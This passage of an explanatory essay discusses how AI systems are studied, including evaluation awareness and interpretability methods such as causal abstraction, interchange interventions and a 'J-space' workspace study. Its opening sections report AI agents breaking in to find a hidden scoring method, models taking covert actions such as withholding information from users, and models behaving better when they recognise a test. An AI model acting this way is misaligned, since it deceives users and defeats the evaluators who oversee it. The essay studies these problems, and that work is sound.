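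Investigators of AI agents can also read what the agents wrote while working, but this is indirect evidence of why the agents acted as they did. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) reviews findings that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent what drove its answer. The model may justify an answer it had already settled on, or leave out the real source of a decision. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku described using the school method for an addition it had done another way. Messages between agents are somewhat better evidence because other agents act on them, so even a message that gives the wrong reason is part of what happened.

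The best test would be to rerun the evaluation with the scoring method published at the start and nothing else changed. If the agents stopped breaking in to look for it, that would strongly support METR's explanation. If they continued, something else must have caused the break-ins. Developers can repeat this test as often as they like by restarting the same agents in an isolated copy of the setting.

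Even a successful test would not show which mechanism produced the behaviour. Training that rewards high scores might have made the agents seek information about any scoring system, or it might have made them explore whatever is behind a locked door, which in this case was the scoring system. Either tendency would produce the same behaviour in July, but the two would produce different behaviour in a setting with locked doors and no scores. To narrow down the process behind a behaviour, Shah and colleagues recommend comparing models that differ in one respect, such as their training. A motive therefore explains an incident well enough to guide repairs to that evaluation, but it is weaker evidence about what the same agents will do elsewhere.

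### Systems that recognise a test

All these methods except reading activations rely on a model behaving the same in tests as it does elsewhere. Holtzman and Tan wrote in 2025 that language models are easier to study than people because they are not subject to observer effects, can be made almost deterministic, and can take part in many experiments at once. They are right in one respect, since asking a model a question leaves its weights unchanged and researchers can put different questions to identical copies. Moore's experimenter could not do this, because there was only one machine and every input disturbed its starting state.

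But a model can sometimes tell that a question is a test. In a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group.

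In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published experiments in which models behaved differently when they recognised a test. The researchers had trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from its users. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, covert behaviour fell in models that were aware of being tested and rose in those that were not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

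A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2 per cent. If the next version recognises 98 per cent, they will measure 0.2 per cent and report a tenfold improvement, although the model behaves the same in real use.

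By February 2026, the problem had limited an outside assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's safety report on the model says that Apollo found no new cases of serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but that the model mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Counting such remarks gives only a lower limit on how often a model responds to signs of a test, because it can do so without writing about them. This is one reason researchers suppressed the corresponding internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of relying on what it wrote.

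### What remains of description by questions

Description by questions is harder for a language model than Wiener's examples suggest. The answer to "Would this model deceive its users?" depends on the wording, the available replies and what the situation looks like, whereas a patient's temperature does not depend on who wants to know, and a thermometer under the tongue hardly affects it.

Most of this calls for more exact questions. "Which country's lives does GPT-4o value most?" has no single answer, but "Which does it choose when it has to choose?" and "What does it say when it may decline?" each have a stable one. In Wiener's terms, an answer holds for an ensemble of situations, and the person asking has to specify which one. Zhou and Ackerman's results show that the rankings do not carry over to an ensemble of writing tasks, but they give no reason to doubt the rankings as descriptions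 of choices.

Recognition of tests is a harder problem, because the inputs that matter most are those from real use, and an artificial test may not be one of them. Testers can copy real requests more closely, or study records of what models did for actual users, as far as privacy allows. Neither is enough for rare and dangerous acts, because nobody wants to wait for real cases and it is difficult to build a convincing imitation of an opportunity to do great harm. As with any closed box, the tests don't show what an untried input would do, and here the untried inputs may be the ones that look real.

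## Testing whether a higher-level description matches the machinery

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and gets every sum right. Somebody proposes that it first computes a + b and then adds c. This is a pattern-level description because it doesn't mention neurons, but it is still a claim about what happens inside the network. Checking the sums can't test that claim, because a network that started with b + c would produce the same ones.

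According to the theory of causal abstraction, a simple model describes a detailed system correctly if interventions on the system have the effects that the model predicts. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose this theory as the foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

### Swapping a value from one run into another

Given 1, 2 and 3, the simple model computes S = 3 and answers 6. Given 4, 5 and 6, it computes S = 9 and answers 15. If we run it on 1, 2 and 3 again but set S to 9, it answers 9 + 3 = 12.

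To try the same thing on the network, researchers choose the activations they think carry S. They record these while the network processes 4, 5 and 6, then paste them in while it processes 1, 2 and 3. If the network outputs 12, it matches the model's prediction. An output of 6 would suggest that the activations don't affect the sum, and an output of 15 would suggest that they carry the whole sum. Geiger and colleagues call the swap an *interchange intervention*. The model's score is the proportion of swaps in which it and the network give the same output.

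One swap is not enough, and this one is particularly weak because rival models predict the same answer. If the activations carried b + c instead of a + b, the network would still answer 12, from 1 + 11. If they carried a + c, it would also answer 12, from 10 + 2. With 4, 6 and 9 as the second set of numbers, it would answer 13 if the activations carried a + b, 16 if they carried b + c and 15 if they carried a + c. Researchers therefore need many pairs, including some on which rival models disagree.

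Activations that held a and b separately would still get a perfect score on these swaps, because a later layer could add them. To find out whether the network has already formed S, one also has to compare inputs with the same subtotal. If the activations carry only S, they should be the same for 4 + 5 and 3 + 6.

The theory requires researchers to state exactly how the network matches the model. They assign a separate group of neurons to each variable in the model and give a rule that translates the group's activations into the variable's value. The remaining neurons go into a group of their own. Geiger and colleagues prove that any such matching amounts to three operations: ignoring some neurons, merging others into one variable, and merging values of that variable.

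Geiger and colleagues give the example of a task with two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The simple model checks each pair and then compares the two results. For triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". If we replace the first result with the one from an input that begins with a square and a triangle, neither pair counts as matching, and the answer should become "true". With three possible shapes in each of four positions, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ways to combine two of them when swapping one of the results. The researchers built a small network by hand to run this algorithm and confirmed that it gave the predicted answer after every swap.

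A trained network is harder to test, because we can't tell from its weights whether it uses the algorithm, and a variable may be spread over many neurons. *Distributed alignment search* rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of the coordinates, and rotates them back. An automatic search finds the rotation with the best score. For a network trained on the shapes task, the search found a rotation under which the algorithm fit the network.

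Swaps have an advantage over amplifying a feature to six times its normal level, as the researchers did in one experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the network itself produced the pasted activations for some input. But their combination with the rest of the network's activity may never occur naturally.

### When the map does the work

A rotation can only turn the axes, so it leaves most of the calculation to the network. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map from activations to variables may be as complicated as one likes, provided it is reversible. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network, given five assumptions:

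1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions suggest how this is possible. Since the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute from them the value each of the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve its input and be able to produce each output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

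Putnam reached a similar conclusion about rocks and automata, but Chalmers could reply that Putnam had matched only a single run. Here the match also covers what would happen under interventions. The network's complete record of its input plays the same role as the roll of paper that let a two-state machine pass for a four-position wheel.

The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. To see how much this matters in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. In a three-layer network that compares pairs, rotations fitted two plausible algorithms much less well in the third layer than in earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network held the results of its comparisons. More complicated maps fitted these algorithms almost perfectly in every layer, so the fit no longer indicated a location. The most complicated map scored over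 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights. An algorithm that copies the first item scored only about 50 per cent with every type of map, apparently because the maps were still too small to fit it.

They also used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other name. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and found maps that fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. An untrained model cannot identify who gets the mango. Its activations preserve the order of the names, but the map must have supplied the ability to use that order.

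Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for restricting the map. If there is reason to believe a network stores the relevant information along straight lines, they suggest allowing only linear maps, such as rotations. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers studying how to read information out of networks had already faced the same problem. Their proposals included controlling for how much a map can memorise and measuring the length of the map's description. The second proposal resembles Millhouse's requirement that a short program be able to find a pattern.

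Testing on new cases also helps, if they are different enough. The complicated maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were also new. A map that has to learn each name separately is closer to a list than to a description of how the model works.

Another safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained network. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, and the rotation's score roughly followed the model's accuracy. The most complicated map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the rotation more, but say they can't justify this formally. There is at least a practical reason to prefer it, since a method that gives the same result before and after training can't show what the network learned.

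### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

Restricting the map still leaves more than one description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical operations such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Their example network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, was so small that every possible sub-network could be checked.

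They found 85 sub-networks, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation such as AND or OR. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for computing XOR and searching for neurons that passed the swap test. Both algorithms achieved perfect scores, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

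These numbers grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

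One neuron can have two correct interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR. If we raise the threshold to 1.5, it computes AND. Both interpretations follow from the more exact statement that the neuron counts the inputs that are on, so it would be wrong to say that it computes only OR.

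The test shows that a circuit is enough to compute XOR by itself, not that the complete network depends on it. Several circuits can each be enough, so finding 85 is less puzzling, and it would be odd to ask which is the real one. To find out whether the network depends on a circuit, one has to disable that circuit and leave the rest intact.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. One could accept any explanation that supports prediction and control, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results. Anyone who wants a single explanation needs stricter tests, such as requiring a causal reason for every part the explanation leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one.

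We should expect several correct descriptions, since Chalmers had already accepted that most systems implement more than one automaton. They become a problem when someone treats one as the only one. Showing that a network's behaviour fits a harmless algorithm doesn't rule out that it also fits a harmful one. Two accounts of how a network computes XOR give the same outputs for all four possible inputs, but they may differ on what will happen if a certain neuron fails. Someone repairing the network would need to know which account is right, and could find out by disabling the neuron.

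### The geometry of belief

Many of these difficulties arise because researchers search for a fit among a huge number of candidates. A match is more convincing when they first work out what organisation a network should have, then look for it with a simple map. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using transformers trained on sequences generated by a probabilistic automaton.

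One such source prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle. An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment should give each state a probability of one third. If the first digit is 1, it is either the fixed 1 or a random 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The observer should therefore give a probability of two thirds to a random digit coming next and one third to the fixed 0. If the second digit is also 1, the fixed 0 must come next. The observer's probabilities for the three states at any moment are called a *belief state*.

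Different belief states can give the same prediction for the next digit. After 01, the observer knows the next digit is random. After 10, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The odds for the next digit are even in both cases, but the predictions for later digits differ.

When a source has three hidden states, we can plot each belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one hidden state. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol would contain a copy of this arrangement of points. For a source called Mess3, the points form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 activations to the triangle, and the mapped points showed the fractal.

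The researchers checked whether their method was flexible enough to produce such a picture from any data. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map to 20 per cent of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

Another source had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next symbol. Their arrangement was missing from the last layer, which is used only to predict the next symbol, but it appeared when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all the layers. Distances between points in the transformer's activations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched differences between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer therefore kept information about symbols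 beyond the next one, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol.

These tests read the activations without changing them, so they don't show that the transformer uses the arrangement to make its predictions. A swap test would paste in the activations for a different belief state and check whether all the later predictions changed to match. The fractal doesn't explain how the layers calculate a belief state from the preceding symbols. Predicting the fractal also requires knowing the source's hidden states, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

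### A workspace in a language model

For a large language model, researchers have to take their prediction from somewhere else. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) takes its prediction from neuroscience. In global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can use. The person can then talk about it, keep it in mind deliberately, reason with it and apply it to new tasks. Most processing never enters the workspace.

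The Anthropic researchers looked for representations in Claude models with the first of these properties, availability for report, and then tested whether they had the others. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the model's tendency to output that token, immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand varied prompts to get one direction per token. They call the method the *Jacobian lens*, and the combinations of a few such directions the *J-space*. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity.

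When a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with the direction for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 becoming prominent in successively later layers, and separate interventions confirmed that those were the layers that mattered for each step.

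This evidence largely avoids the objection about complicated maps. The lens is linear, and the researchers calculated it from general text rather than fitting it to spiders or legs. They also found the unspoken concepts by a second method that did not use the lens, and divided each representation into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part was about 10 to 15 per cent of the representation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when they held the J-space part fixed.

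If the J-space is like a workspace, routine tasks should not depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so the information that kept it writing in Spanish must have been available outside the J-space.

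Content in a workspace should also be available for many uses. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent together. But across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 such swaps gave the predicted answer, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. The lens also covers only concepts that a single token can name, so some failures may come from the lens rather than the model.

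Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model has the brain's architecture. In the theory, processors compete for a place in the workspace, which then sends content back to them through loops. A transformer has no obviously separate processors, and it shares content in one pass through its layers. It is also unclear whether anything in the model corresponds to "ignition", the sudden entry of content into the workspace that is supposed to happen in the brain. Replacing "spider" with "ant" shows that the concept affects the answer, but explaining how the model gets from "spider" to 8 would require tracing the components that use the concept.

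Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux with the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the work. Anthropic also invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment. In their reply, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that the study was still changing, partly because of their questions, while they corresponded with one of its researchers. Their involvement probably improved the tests, but it also makes their commentary less independent than a review of a finished study.

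Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the results do not show whether Claude has experiences. The swaps test whether a representation is available for report and reasoning, which is a different question from Jonas's about whether hunger matters to the animal that feels it.
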